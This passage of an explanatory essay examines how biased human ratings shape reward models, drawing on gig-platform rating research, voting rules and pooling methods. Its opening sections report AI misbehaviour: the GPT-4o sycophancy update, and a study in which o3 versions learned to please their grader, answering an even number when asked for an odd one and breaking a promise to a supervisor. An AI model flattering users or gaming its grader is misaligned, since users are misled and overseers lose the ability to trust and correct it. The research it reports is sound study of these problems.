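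Such trials measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and how much people use the model. If users give a thumbs up to flattery, they will do so in both the trial and the training data, so the trial was likely to have the same bias it was meant to detect. The testers' unease was more useful, probably because it came from a different kind of judgement.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24 and completed it the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to block a launch over bad behaviour even when user trials look good.

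All this is OpenAI's own early assessment. The company says the thumbs reward "likely" amplified the shift, but it doesn't report training the same model without that reward, so we don't know how much the ratings contributed. Memory may have contributed too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a short user profile before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points on average across 14 models, with no further training.

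### Models that learn to please the grader

In the cases so far, training strengthens a particular trait, such as agreement. A model could also learn a more general habit of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. The grader is whatever scores the model's output, and in their study it is an automated code grader rather than a person.

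In one reported example, a user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 model for a random odd number. A stray block of text in the prompt suggested that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4.

Reward-seeking is normally hard to detect, because a model that serves the grader and a model that serves the user behave the same way when the grader and the user prefer the same thing. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader preferred one coding style and users preferred another, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy uses the coding style the grader prefers in its training documents, the model is reward-seeking. The researchers didn't state these preferences in the prompt, because a model may recognise that as a test.

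They applied this method to four versions of o3 from different stages of one training run, which included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more strongly with the grader. When the conflict in the documents was instead between users and the company's leadership, the model's choices changed much less over the run.

The researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but then needed the tool to finish the job. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

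*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tests its method on models trained to please a known party. The method usually identified the right party, but a model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The main evidence comes from a single training run and mostly short coding tasks. It is strong evidence that this run increased reward-seeking, but weaker evidence about chatbots trained on human preferences.

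Explanations of why some training runs produce reward-seeking and others don't are still mostly theoretical. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to suggest that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, presumably because guessing what the grader will reward is useful in many tasks.

A reward-seeking model trained on biased labels might be harder to correct. If a developer finds that raters favour flattery and retrains on better labels, a model with a simple habit of flattery should lose it. But Højmark and colleagues warn that training against bad behaviour may only change what a reward-seeking model predicts the grader will reward. Such a model could stop flattering people where it predicts a check and continue elsewhere. The study did not test this with human raters, so the risk is an inference.

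### The difference from platforms

On a platform, a biased rating changes what happens to the worker. Workers may adapt to customers in other ways, but they can't change their race to get better ratings.

In RLHF, the developer adjusts the model being rated until its responses suit the raters. If raters mark down toasts in Scots, the model writes fewer of them. Users who would have liked a Scots toast are then less likely to get one, though no worker loses pay.

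This can also hide the bias from later checks. Raters can reveal a preference for a trait only when one reply in a pair has it and the other doesn't. If the base model shows the trait half the time, half of random pairs are mixed. Once the model shows it 88% of the time, only 21% are, and at 98% only about 4% are. The restaurant chain could still find lower scores for women after years of biased ratings, as long as women still worked there. But a developer who collects new comparisons from the trained model may find hardly any pairs that could show the raters' bias, and would have to reuse the old comparisons or write replies without the trait.

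## Can a different rating scale prevent the bias?

On one home-repair platform, the racial gap in customer ratings almost disappeared after the company replaced five stars with thumbs up or down. On a freelance marketplace, researchers instead gave customers more ways to praise, which reduced a different problem, rating inflation. Nobody seems to have tested whether either change reduces bias among people who rate AI replies. The math of reward models suggests that switching to thumbs would reduce bias less in AI training than it did on the home-repair platform.

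### From five stars to a thumb

Botelho, Jun and colleagues (2025) studied 69,971 ratings from a platform that sends workers to homes in the United States and Canada. Their paper is titled *Scale dichotomization reduces customer racial discrimination and income inequality*, where "dichotomization" means reducing a scale to two options. The ratings came from 100,759 completed jobs, according to Rice Business' *Thumbs Up*, so customers apparently rated about seven in ten jobs, a far higher share than in the restaurant study.

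At first, customers gave workers one to five stars. A lower average reduced a worker's share of the revenue from later jobs, according to Rotman Insights Hub's *When star ratings turn sour*. The platform then switched to a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating without announcing it.

| | White workers | Non-white workers |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating before the switch | 4.79 stars | 4.72 stars |
| Five-star ratings before the switch | 86.9% | 83.4% |
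| Pay for the same work before the switch | $1.00 | $0.91 |
| Thumbs up after the switch | 95.9% | 95.4% |

(Rice Business gives the thumbs-up figures in a passage about the experiments, but a brief by the Institute for Gender and the Economy reports about 95% for both groups on the platform itself. Rice Business also puts the gap in five-star ratings at 3.5 points in one place and 3.9 in another.)

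Among workers who joined after the switch, white and non-white workers earned the same for the same job. Earlier workers presumably still had their old star ratings, which could have kept affecting their pay.

The switch came without warning, so customers and workers couldn't prepare for it, and a sudden change in the ratings probably came from the new form. But the new form may have changed the question as well as the number of options. According to Rotman Insights Hub, the thumbs question asked whether customers would use the contractor again. Someone can find a repair merely decent and still be happy to call the same person next time. The platform's data therefore can't separate the effect of having two options from the effect of asking a different question.

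### How much of the gap would have closed anyway?

A thumbs up is easier to earn than five stars, and this alone makes the gap smaller. Suppose a customer gives the top rating when their impression of the job clears a bar, and that the chance follows the same curve as in the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(\text{top rating}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(m-t)}}$$

Here $m$ is the average impression a group of workers makes and $t$ is the height of the bar. Prejudice lowers $m$, and a drop of 0.28 turns 86.9% into 83.4%.

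If the bar for a thumbs up were lowered until white workers got one 95.9% of the time, and the prejudice stayed at 0.28, non-white workers would get one 94.7% of the time. The gap would shrink from 3.5 points to 1.2 even though customers were as prejudiced as before. The actual gap was 0.5 points, which corresponds to a shift of 0.12.

On these assumptions, the easier bar explains about three quarters of the narrowing, and a change in how customers judged explains the rest. The curve is a guess chosen for convenience, and because a half-point gap is so small, chance could change it a lot.

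The workers benefit either way, because their pay depended on the ratings rather than on customers' private opinions. But the calculation weakens one argument for prejudice as the cause. If non-white workers had done slightly worse repairs, the lower bar would have shrunk the resulting gap in ratings too. Experiments in which the work is identical are better evidence of whether prejudice is the cause.

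A thumbs scale doesn't guarantee equal ratings. TaskRabbit used thumbs when Hannák and colleagues collected their data, and Black workers still had lower ratings than white workers with similar records. That study couldn't control for the quality of the work, so it doesn't refute the new one, but it is a reason to doubt that every platform would get the same result.

### Judging only good or bad

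Botelho and colleagues think the five-star scale makes a subtle kind of racism easier. A customer who is pleased with a non-white electrician can give four stars instead of five and still regard that as a good rating, even though ratings are so inflated that four stars is a bad one. With only a thumbs up or thumbs down, the same customer could mark the electrician down only by calling good work bad, which most people won't do.

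The star averages only partly fit this explanation. If every missing five-star rating had become a four, the gap of 3.5 percentage points would have lowered the average by 0.035 stars. The actual difference was twice that, 0.07 stars, so some of the gap must have come from ratings of three stars or fewer, unless the two sets of figures cover slightly different ratings.

The researchers tested this explanation in online experiments, the first with 652 participants, by asking people to rate equally good work by white and non-white workers. The thumbs scale made the most difference among people with what psychologists call modern racist beliefs, meaning a reluctance to acknowledge racial inequality. With five stars, these people were more likely to give non-white workers low ratings.

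Two more experiments, with 1,435 and 528 participants, looked at why. The most useful test kept the five stars but told participants to consider only whether the work was good or bad. *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings*, the researchers' own account, reports that participants with stronger modern racist beliefs who received this instruction rated non-white workers higher than participants with similar beliefs who used five stars without it. Katherine DeCelles, one of the researchers, calls this the most interesting discovery in the Erb Institute's *How One Simple Design Change Helped Eliminate Racial Bias in Customer Ratings*.

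This is good evidence that two options can change how people judge, because the scale and the work both stayed the same here. It also suggests that a platform could keep its stars and add a sentence, which would be easier than changing the scale. Participants also said that their opinions were less likely to affect their ratings when they had only two options, but this is weaker evidence because people are poor judges of their own prejudice.

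This evidence has fairly serious limits. The field data come from one platform, and the research focused on male workers, so it provides little evidence about women. The researchers also warn that people in online studies often know that someone is watching and hide their views on race. They ask for replications, but none seems to have appeared.

### Words instead of stars

Garg and Johari (2019), in *Designing Informative Rating Systems*, addressed rating inflation instead. Their experiment ran for 90 days in 2018 on the same labour market where Filippas and colleagues had tracked rising ratings over nine years. After each job, the platform asked most employers one extra, optional question about the freelancer. It randomly assigned employers different versions of the question and kept their answers private.

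In one version, employers gave an overall rating from 0 to 5. In another, they answered the same question by choosing from "terrible", "mediocre", "good", "great", "phenomenal", and "best possible freelancer". In a third, they compared the freelancer with others they had hired, from "worst freelancer I've hired" to "best freelancer I've hired". In a fourth, they answered a question about their expectations.

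When employers rated freelancers with numbers, 80.6% of ratings were the highest possible, but when they chose among worded answers, the top answer never got more than 35.8%. Employers who give five stars to any competent freelancer are apparently much more reluctant to call one the best they have ever hired.

Employers were still generous. They rated more than 80% of freelancers above average or better compared with other hires. But each word scale had three positive answers, so employers could praise nearly everyone and still show whom they liked most.

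Privacy doesn't explain the difference, because the numeric answers were private too. One version told employers that their answer would not affect the freelancer's score, but the average only rose from 3.76 to 3.78. Shuffling the answer options lowered the average to 3.46, so some employers were partly choosing based on an option's position on the screen.

To test whether the verbal ratings were a better measure of quality, Garg and Johari checked whether employers hired the same freelancer again during the test. The rehire rate was 1.56 times the average after a top answer in the comparison with other hires, and 1.18 times the average after a top numeric score. The difference is partly due to how many freelancers received each top rating, since the best third should be rehired more often than the best four fifths on any scale. But the numeric scores clearly failed to distinguish between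 freelancers within that larger group.

Garg and Johari also estimated each freelancer's quality from ratings by employers who had seen other versions of the question. Verbal ratings separated good freelancers from mediocre ones better than numeric ratings did. The quality estimates are rough because they are often based on about three ratings per freelancer.

The word ratings didn't rise noticeably during the 90 days. When the same market introduced a star scale in 2007, the average rose by about 0.3 stars in the first three months. But among employers who gave many ratings, the word ratings rose by as much as one point over 100 ratings. They might have risen faster if the platform had used them to decide who got work.

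Thumbs ratings address target bias and worded ratings address inflation, but each could worsen the problem the other addresses. Thumbs also discard detail. By the entropy measure, knowing only whether a rating was five stars can provide up to 0.61 bits of information when 85% of ratings are, while a thumbs rating that is up 95% of the time can provide at most 0.29 bits. These figures weigh against Rice Business's argument that the lost detail hardly matters because 85% of customers give five stars anyway.

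A scale that uses words brings back finer distinctions, which also leave room to rate someone slightly lower. A prejudiced employer could call a Black freelancer "great" and an equally good white one "phenomenal" without feeling unfair to either. But if prejudice affects ratings because the grades are vague, clearer grades might reduce its effect. Garg and Johari report no comparison by race or gender that could settle this.

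### A better yes-or-no question

A platform that offers only two rating options can still choose what question to ask. *Designing Optimal Binary Rating Systems* (Garg and Johari, 2019) treats this choice as a mathematical problem, in which the question determines how likely a worker of a given quality is to get a positive rating. Almost everyone would look good if customers were asked "Was this the worst experience you've ever had?", and almost everyone would look bad if they were asked whether it was the best. The best question lets the platform rank workers correctly after the fewest ratings.

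In one example with three workers, the best gets positive ratings 50% of the time and the worst 10% of the time. The middle worker should ideally get them about 28% of the time. This is slightly below the 30% midpoint because a share near 10% varies less by chance than one near 50%, so the platform needs a smaller gap to separate the bottom two workers than the top two.

The right question also depends on the purpose of the ratings. A platform that mainly wants to find its worst workers should ask a question that the better half pass at least 80% of the time, so that the answers mostly distinguish among the other half. Garg and Johari conclude that vague thumbs-up/thumbs-down questions, which nearly everyone passes, are a very slow way to rank people.

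A vague question can take many ratings to distinguish a good worker from a mediocre one. If it gets a yes for 97% of the good worker's jobs and 95% of the mediocre one's, each worker needs about 770 ratings before the gap is twice its standard error. If a harder question gets a yes 60% of the time for the good worker and 40% for the mediocre one, about 48 ratings each are enough.

Unfortunately, a harder question also makes prejudice show more in the ratings. If the bar were set so that half of white workers' jobs passed, the shift of 0.28 would lower non-white workers' pass rate by about 7 percentage points instead of 1.2. The easy question on the home-repair platform hid much of the prejudice, but it probably also hid much of the difference between good and mediocre work. The good-or-bad instruction is therefore more promising, since it seems to have changed the judgements themselves.

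### Finer scales in AI training

Research on AI training seems at first to point the other way. In their second experiment, Ali and colleagues made three versions of the same toxicity ratings. One kept the original five answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", another merged them into disagree, neutral and agree, and the third kept only disagree and agree. They trained seven language models on each version, using direct preference optimisation as before.

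| Scale | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Five-point | 0.242 |
| Three-point | 0.225 |
| Binary | 0.198 |

Five points therefore reduced toxicity 22% more than two. The difference between them was statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.014.

This doesn't contradict the home-repair study, because everyone in the experiment answered on a five-point scale and the researchers recoded the answers into two options afterwards. If a two-option scale reduces bias by changing how people judge, merging five-point answers can't reproduce the effect. A rater who marked a reply down from "agree" to "neutral" out of prejudice did so before the answers were merged. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that recoding may not preserve what the answers meant, and recommend collecting ratings on each scale directly.

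The binary version also left out every neutral answer, so it contained less data. Coarser scales also produce more ties, and a method that learns from a better and a worse reply can't learn from a tie. If all five answers were equally common, two random ratings would differ 80% of the time. After merging into three answers, they would differ 64% of the time, and only 32% of the original pairs would contain one "agree" and one "disagree". Fewer useful pairs could explain some of the weaker result, though that depends on how the researchers built the pairs.

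Most importantly, the experiment measured how toxic the models were after training, not whether the scale changed a gap between groups. A developer could accept slightly weaker training in return for fairer ratings, just as a platform might, but this experiment doesn't show whether that trade is possible.

The paper's survey analysis is slightly more relevant here. The researchers merged the five answers into three before comparing groups, and men still found the replies less toxic than women did. So the gap didn't come only from women choosing "strongly agree" where men chose "agree". But this is a difference between groups of raters, while the home-repair study was about target bias.

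Some biases would probably survive even if raters actually gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. The bias toward flattery did in the GPT-4o update, whose extra reward came from such ratings. A two-option scale helps when a rater thinks a reply is good but would mark it down slightly for an irrelevant trait. It doesn't help if that trait is what makes the reply seem good.

### Thumbs and the reward model

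The easier bar seems to explain most of the narrowing of the ratings gap on the home-repair platform, but it may have no effect in RLHF. Suppose a developer trains a reward model to predict thumbs with the same curve as above. The model's scores then correspond to $m-t$, not to the share of thumbs up. From ratings of 95.9% and 94.7%, a model with enough data would recover the full shift of 0.28, undoing the compression that protected the workers' pay.

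A real change in how people judge would carry over to the trained model. Suppose raters mark replies down by 0.28 for their dialect, and a policy is trained with a $\beta$ of 10, where $\beta$ is the strength of training from the earlier formula. A base model that writes standard English half the time would then write it 94% of the time. If a two-option scale cut the penalty to 0.12, as the platform's figures suggest, the model would write standard English 77% of the time, so much of the bias would remain. These calculations assume that switching to thumbs up or down would shrink the dialect penalty as it shrank the racial gap.

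### Comparisons force a choice

Most preference data for AI comes from pairwise comparisons, which also have two options but leave more room for prejudice than a thumbs up or down. Two electricians who both do good work can both get a thumbs up, so a customer's slight prejudice usually makes no difference. But a rater who has to choose between two equally good replies may choose based on a slight prejudice.

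With a shift of 0.28 and a bar as low as the home-repair platform's, two equally good replies would both get a thumbs up about nine times in ten. If raters had to choose between them, they would pick the reply without the disfavoured cue 57% of the time. Comparing replies removes differences in leniency, and with them most inflation, but it makes a shared preference for one kind of reply easier to pick up.

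One remedy would be to let raters say that two replies are about equally good, much as they could by giving both a thumbs up. A developer could also ignore preferences that raters call slight, though this would discard small but real differences in quality too. The research on scales described here tested neither idea, and a prejudiced rater might not notice that the two replies were equal.

Comparisons aren't always the best training data, even apart from bias. Ali and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler in which reward models learned better from graded scores than from pairwise preferences. Raters agreed with each other about equally in both formats.

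### Combining ratings and comparisons

Goldberger and Rudi (2026) propose using both in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*. They study how to choose a few good items from a large pool, such as job applicants or language models, with a limited budget for human judgements.

Thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings take little effort, and a few are enough to show whether an item is roughly good or bad. But they don't rank items of similar quality well, and one person's thumbs up may mean more than another's. Comparisons are better for distinguishing similar items, but they are inefficient at the start because 100 items make 4,950 possible pairs, and comparing the two worst doesn't help anyone choose the best.

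The method therefore starts mostly with thumbs and moves towards comparisons among the leading items. It also infers how items rank when nobody has compared them directly. If A beats B, B beats C, and C beats D, then A is probably better than D. In simulations, the combination beat the few existing methods for this problem.

Combining thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings with comparisons is more efficient, but it doesn't remove a bias that all raters share. The model assumes each item has a single hidden quality that produces both its ratings and its comparison results. If every rater prefers standard English, that preference becomes part of the "quality" the method estimates. Saving comparisons for the closest contenders could make the bias worse, because a small prejudice matters most when two items are nearly equal.

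Still, the two kinds of judgement could be useful together in AI training. A comparison shows which reply a rater preferred, but not whether it was good. A thumbs up or down on each reply would show the developer when both were acceptable. If raters approved of both versions of a reply but regularly chose the one in standard English, the developer would know that the kind of English affected their choice but not their approval. That preference might reflect prejudice or taste, but the developer could look into it.

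### Several yes-or-no questions

For cases that need more detail, Botelho and colleagues suggest several well-defined criteria, each with two options, instead of one overall score. A customer might say whether the electrician arrived on time, the lights worked, and the price matched the quote. Someone judging the retirement toast might say whether it names the right colleague, stays under two minutes and avoids embarrassing them.

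Asking several specific questions seems sensible because each one leaves less to the rater's general impression. It also separates judgements that a single score would combine. In the survey by Ali and colleagues, when people rated a reply as emotionally aware, they also rated it as toxic about a fifth of the time. With only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, they would have to decide which mattered more, and the developer wouldn't see that decision.

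But specific questions alone don't keep prejudice out. In the online class described earlier, students gave instructors they believed were women lower scores for promptness, even though they could have checked it. They rated it on a graded scale, so a yes-or-no question about whether work came back by the promised date might have done better. A question like "Is the tone professional?" would guard against prejudice much less well, because a rater who thinks Scots sounds unprofessional can honestly answer no.

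Adding up the answers to five yes-or-no questions produces another graded scale, from 0 to 5, and small biases in the answers can add up too. The developer also has to decide how much each question counts. That may be better than leaving the weights to each rater's mood, but it gives the developer more say over what counts as a good reply.

### A direct test

To find out whether thumbs reduce bias in AI training, researchers could ask people who speak African American Language to write realistic chatbot replies in both dialects, with the same content. They would randomly assign annotators to one of several formats:

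- five stars
- five stars with the instruction to judge only good or bad
- thumbs up or down
- a scale in words
- comparisons, with and without an option for "equally good"

Each annotator should see only one version of any reply. Someone who saw both side by side would guess the purpose and might hide their preference. For the comparisons, annotators could judge each version against the same third reply.

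Some replies should also contain real mistakes. Otherwise, a format that led raters to approve every reply would look perfectly fair. A good format would shrink the rating gap between dialects while still separating sound replies from faulty ones.

The researchers would then train a reward model on each format's data, starting from the same language model, and compare the reward models' scores for the matched replies. Training a policy on each reward model would show how much of the gap carries over to the policy's behaviour. This step matters because raw percentages can make an easy scale look fairer than it is.

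Such a test needs a lot of ratings. If the two scales produced the same percentages as on the home-repair platform, researchers would need about 2,600 independent ratings for each dialect on each scale, or a little over 10,000 in all, for the usual 80% chance of detecting that the gap had shrunk from 3.5 points to 0.5. They would need about 20,000 for each, or 80,000 in all, to show that the underlying shift had fallen from 0.28 to 0.12 and that an easier bar wasn't the whole explanation. That is more than Botelho and colleagues had from the platform, so the field data alone could hardly have settled the question.

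The test would need fewer ratings if the material were harder. If annotators approved of only about half the replies, 5,000 ratings for each dialect on each scale would be enough.

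## Does pooling many raters remove the bias?

Pooling averages out random errors, and it can cancel biases that point in opposite directions. It doesn't remove a bias that most raters share, and a majority vote can make such a bias stronger. Some pooling rules do more than count votes, for instance by rewarding agreement between people who usually disagree. These rules can counter a prejudice held by only one group, but not one shared by raters in every group.

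### What averaging can do

Take the two retirement toasts again. Reply A, in Scots, is better by 0.3 points, but every rater marks dialect down by 0.5, so raters pick reply B, in standard English, 55% of the time. If $m$ independent raters judge this pair, and a share $p$ of the whole population would pick B, then the share of the $m$ raters who pick B has a variance of

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{m}$$

*Judging with Confidence* (2025), a paper on training AI judges to predict how people's preferences divide, proves that the share of raters who prefer a response is an unbiased estimate of the share of the population that prefers it. In statistics, "unbiased" means that if 55% of people prefer the worse toast, the estimate doesn't tend to land above or below 55%, not that the 55% is fair. The typical error is five percentage points with 100 raters and half a point with 10,000, so adding raters measures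 the preference for the worse toast more precisely but doesn't correct it.

Averaging helps when raters' prejudices differ. If only half of the raters mark Scots down, the average penalty is 0.25, which is less than A's lead in quality, and A wins about 51% of the time. If some raters mark Scots up, the two biases may cancel out entirely. Adding raters can therefore reduce a bias only if their prejudices differ from those of the existing raters.

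A large pool may also hold less information than its size suggests, because raters' errors may be correlated. By the formula that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use for annotators who share a workplace, 100 raters whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 provide about as much information as 9 independent raters, and 1,000 provide as much as 9.9. *Odds Law* (2026), a theoretical paper on how groups of solvers reach reliable answers, points out that this equivalent number of independent raters can never exceed one divided by the correlation. For the toasts, a correlation of 0.1 raises the typical error with 100 raters from 5 percentage points to 16.

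Such correlation only makes the average less certain. A shared bias shifts the average, even when the raters judge independently.

### When a vote makes the bias worse

Developers often want a single label for each pair, and they can get one by majority vote. Suppose they do this for many pairs like the two toasts and train the reward model only on which response won each vote. They then train a policy with a $\beta$ of 5, starting from a model that writes in standard English half the time.

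| Raters per pair | Majority picks standard English | Trained policy writes standard English |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 73% |
| 3 | 57% | 82% |
| 11 | 63% | 94% |
| 101 | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | practically always |

Majority voting strengthens the bias in this example without making any rater more prejudiced. It discards the margin, so votes of 51 to 50 and 101 to 0 produce the same label. Preference datasets usually have only a few raters per pair, but the table suggests that even three can have this effect. The effect is weaker when raters' votes are correlated. At a correlation of 0.1, the majority of 101 raters would pick standard English only about 62% of the time.

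A majority vote exaggerates the lead of whichever reply most raters prefer, and sometimes that is the better reply. If prejudice cuts the share of raters who pick the better reply from 70% to 60%, a majority of 101 independent raters still picks it 98% of the time, so the prejudice barely affects the labels. *Odds Law* gives the general result that, as the number of voters grows, the share of wrong verdicts approaches the share of cases in which some common influence makes each voter more likely to be wrong than right. Voting therefore removes most of the bias when one reply is clearly better, but makes it worse when the two are close enough in quality for prejudice to change which one most raters prefer. In RLHF the same model often writes both replies, so many pairs are probably close in quality.

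### Keeping every rating

The simplest alternative is to train on each judgement separately. A reward model fitted to the individual choices learns that raters prefer standard English 55% of the time and scores it 0.2 higher, whether each pair has three raters or a thousand. The model still learns the raters' bias, but pooling more raters doesn't increase it.

In their third experiment, Ali and colleagues compared five ways of handling disagreement among raters. They started from the same 5,475 toxicity ratings of 1,761 replies, about three per reply, and again trained seven language models on each resulting version of the data.

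| What the training data kept | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| The average rating, rounded to the nearest answer | 0.229 |
| The majority's rating | 0.158 |
| The first rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Only ratings on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than taking the majority vote did. The researchers conclude that disagreement contains useful information, and that majority vote and consensus suppress minority views.

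That may be right, but differences in the amount of data may also explain some of the results. Raters agreed fully on only about 15% of replies, so the consensus version had perhaps 260 replies to learn from. That alone could explain its poor result. Keeping every rating also gives the model about three times as many labels as keeping one per reply. The amount of data can't explain everything, though, since averaging also leaves one label per reply and did almost as well as keeping every rating.

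Comparing averaging with using the first rater is more informative, because both rules give each reply one label. Averaging three ratings reduces noise, which would help even if no rater held a minority view. A majority vote among three people with five possible answers reduces noise poorly. If all answers were equally common, the three people would give three different answers 48% of the time, leaving no majority.

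This is good evidence for averaging ratings rather than voting when each item has only a few raters. But it is little evidence about prejudice, because GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' overall toxicity, and the researchers didn't check whether any of the five rules brought the models closer to one group's standards than another's.

### Giving reliable raters more weight

Averaging gives a careless rater as much weight as a careful one. In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a remedy that is still used. They developed it to combine doctors' assessments of patients. The method starts with a rough guess at the right answers, such as the majority's answers. It then estimates each rater's error rate against those guesses, uses the error rates to make better guesses, and repeats both steps until the answers stop changing.

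If there are two possible answers and a rater is right with probability $a$ whichever is true, that rater's vote gets a weight of

$$\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$$

A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. A single 90% rater therefore outvotes five 60% raters.

This method works well against carelessness but badly against shared prejudice, because it measures raters' accuracy by the pool's consensus. If four raters in five mark Scots down, the fifth will disagree with them on exactly those pairs where dialect determines the choice. The method will count these disagreements as mistakes and give the fifth rater less weight. Cai and Li's attentiveness score has a similar weakness.

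Methods of this kind also assume that each item has one true answer, as Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) point out in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*. That assumption is reasonable for a diagnosis but much less so for toxicity or ethics, where people may keep disagreeing no matter how many of them a developer asks.

Some later methods model the shared errors directly. *JABER* (2026) describes a system for pooling human and AI judgements that, when raters agree, considers both that the label may be right and that the raters may share a bias. It also cites a method called CARE, which tries to separate the quality of a label from factors that influence several AI judges at once. This work responds to concerns about AI judges with common training data, but the reasoning applies to people too. Agreement alone can't show which explanation is correct, so a developer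 would need outside evidence, such as checked answers, which a retirement toast doesn't have.

### Finer scales leave more to work with

Kagrecha and colleagues studied a different problem, how to predict what a whole population would say from the ratings of a few people. They asked 39 crowdworkers in Thailand 1,020 questions about social attitudes, such as how comfortable they feel discussing politics with relatives at holiday gatherings. Everyone answered every question on an 11-point scale. They then used some of the answers from about half the group to predict how the other half had answered.

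They compared an ordinary average, pulled slightly towards the typical pattern of answers, with a neural network that learned how to combine the ratings. On the 11-point scale, the network needed 54% fewer raters to do as well as averaging. On a five-point scale it needed 44% fewer, or about 10 raters instead of 18. With only two possible answers the network barely helped, needing 17 raters instead of 18.

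Ratings on a fine scale contain information about the rater that averaging ignores. If the network has learned that one person is harsh, it can adjust for that severity and treat a mildly negative score from them as a sign that most others will be positive. A thumbs down from the same person contains much less of this information.

The advantage is somewhat smaller for the kind of prediction that reward models make, where the network needed 29% fewer raters on a five-point scale. The network also needs extra ratings to learn from, and in a worked example with 10,000 items the total saving is 20%, or 160,000 ratings instead of 200,000. The researchers did not train a language model on the pooled ratings, so they inferred the benefit for RLHF. Like Ali and colleagues, they created the shorter scales by merging answers from the long one, which has the same drawback.

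All this makes better use of a small budget. But the network is trained to predict the population's ratings, so its predictions will include the population's prejudices. The result is also in tension with the finding from the home-repair platform, where switching to thumbs up or down nearly closed the racial gap in ratings. A two-option scale may make raters fairer, but it also leaves little for sophisticated pooling to improve.

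### The voting rule inside a reward model

A reward model has to merge conflicting choices into a single score, so it applies a pooling rule even if the developer hasn't picked one. Siththaranjan and co-authors identified this rule for cases where raters differ in ways that don't appear in the model's input, such as belonging to different groups or reading the instructions differently. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) explains that standard training then ranks replies in the same order as a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how many head-to-head votes it wins against all the others.

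The paper illustrates this with five people choosing a colour. Two of them prefer red to green and green to blue. The other three prefer blue to red and red to green. The votes add up as follows:

- red gets five votes against green and two against blue, so 7
- blue gets three against red and three against green, so 6
- green gets none against red and two against blue, so 2

Red wins, although a majority prefers blue to either of the other colours. Red is nobody's last choice, so the result isn't obviously unfair. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the Borda count as a rule that favours consensus options and smooths over sharp disagreement.

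More strangely, the result depends on which other options are included. Without green, blue beats red by three votes to two. In RLHF, the developer chooses which replies raters compare, so adding a batch of mediocre replies could change which of two good ones scores higher, even if no rater changes their mind.

Pairwise choices also record little about how strongly people feel. Suppose 60 of 100 raters slightly prefer a toast with a joke about a guest's accent to a plain one, and the other 40 find the joke insulting. A reward model trained on their choices would score the toast with the joke 0.41 higher. If the same people had given star ratings, the first group might have averaged 4.2 for the joke and 4.0 for the plain toast, and the second group 1 and 4. The overall averages would then have been 2.9 for the joke and 4.0 for the plain toast. Comparing replies cancels out differences in raters'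 leniency, but here it also hides how much the joke hurts a minority.

The damage has a limit if strong feelings make people choose more consistently. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) assumes that each reply has a value between 0 and 1 for each rater, and that choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with the difference in value multiplied by a constant $k$. The average value of the best reply is then at most

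$$\left(\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}\right)^2$$

times the average value of the Borda winner. For $k=1$ this is about 1.2, so little can go wrong. For $k=10$ it is 25. When $k$ is that large, a rater picks the preferred reply almost every time unless the two are nearly equal, so a mild preference and a fierce one look alike.

Researchers have since proposed replacements. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports that Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) showed that giving some comparisons more weight in training can make the reward model respect majority preferences. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes aligning the policy with groups in proportion to their share of the population, so that a 30% minority would have roughly 30% of the influence on the model's behavior.

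These answers address whose preferences should count when people want different things, but they don't help with the toasts. Hollender and Kraiczy's method also guarantees that a reply every rater prefers will rank higher, a property nearly everyone would want in a voting rule. But if every rater prefers a toast in standard English to a better one in Scots, the guarantee preserves their prejudice by ranking the worse toast higher.

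### Training for the least satisfied group

MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and co-authors introduced in 2024, is meant for minorities that ordinary training neglects. The developer sorts raters into groups, trains a separate reward model on each group's comparisons, and looks for the policy that does best by whichever group it serves worst:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{u}\;\big[\,\text{average reward of }\pi\text{ for group }u\;-\;\text{penalty for leaving the base model}\,\big]$$

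Suppose one policy scores 5 with a group of 90% of raters and 1 with the remaining 10%, and another policy scores 4 and 3 with the same two groups. The first has the higher average, 4.6 against 3.9, so ordinary training would favour it. MaxMin-RLHF would choose the second, because its lowest group score is 3 and the first policy's is 1.

*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated one of the original experiments, in which a majority prefers positive film reviews and a minority prefers concise ones. The method served the minority about as well as the majority only when the minority made up at least roughly 20% of raters. When the minority was smaller, its reward model had too few comparisons to learn from, so the method worked worst for small minorities, even though they needed it most.

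Their own version uses everyone's comparisons to learn which features of a reply people care about, and each group's comparisons only to learn how much that group weights each one. It can therefore learn what a concise review looks like from the majority's comparisons, and it needs the minority's only to learn how much they value concision. On tasks that included dialogue and mathematical reasoning, the researchers report a win rate up to 20% higher than MaxMin-RLHF's.

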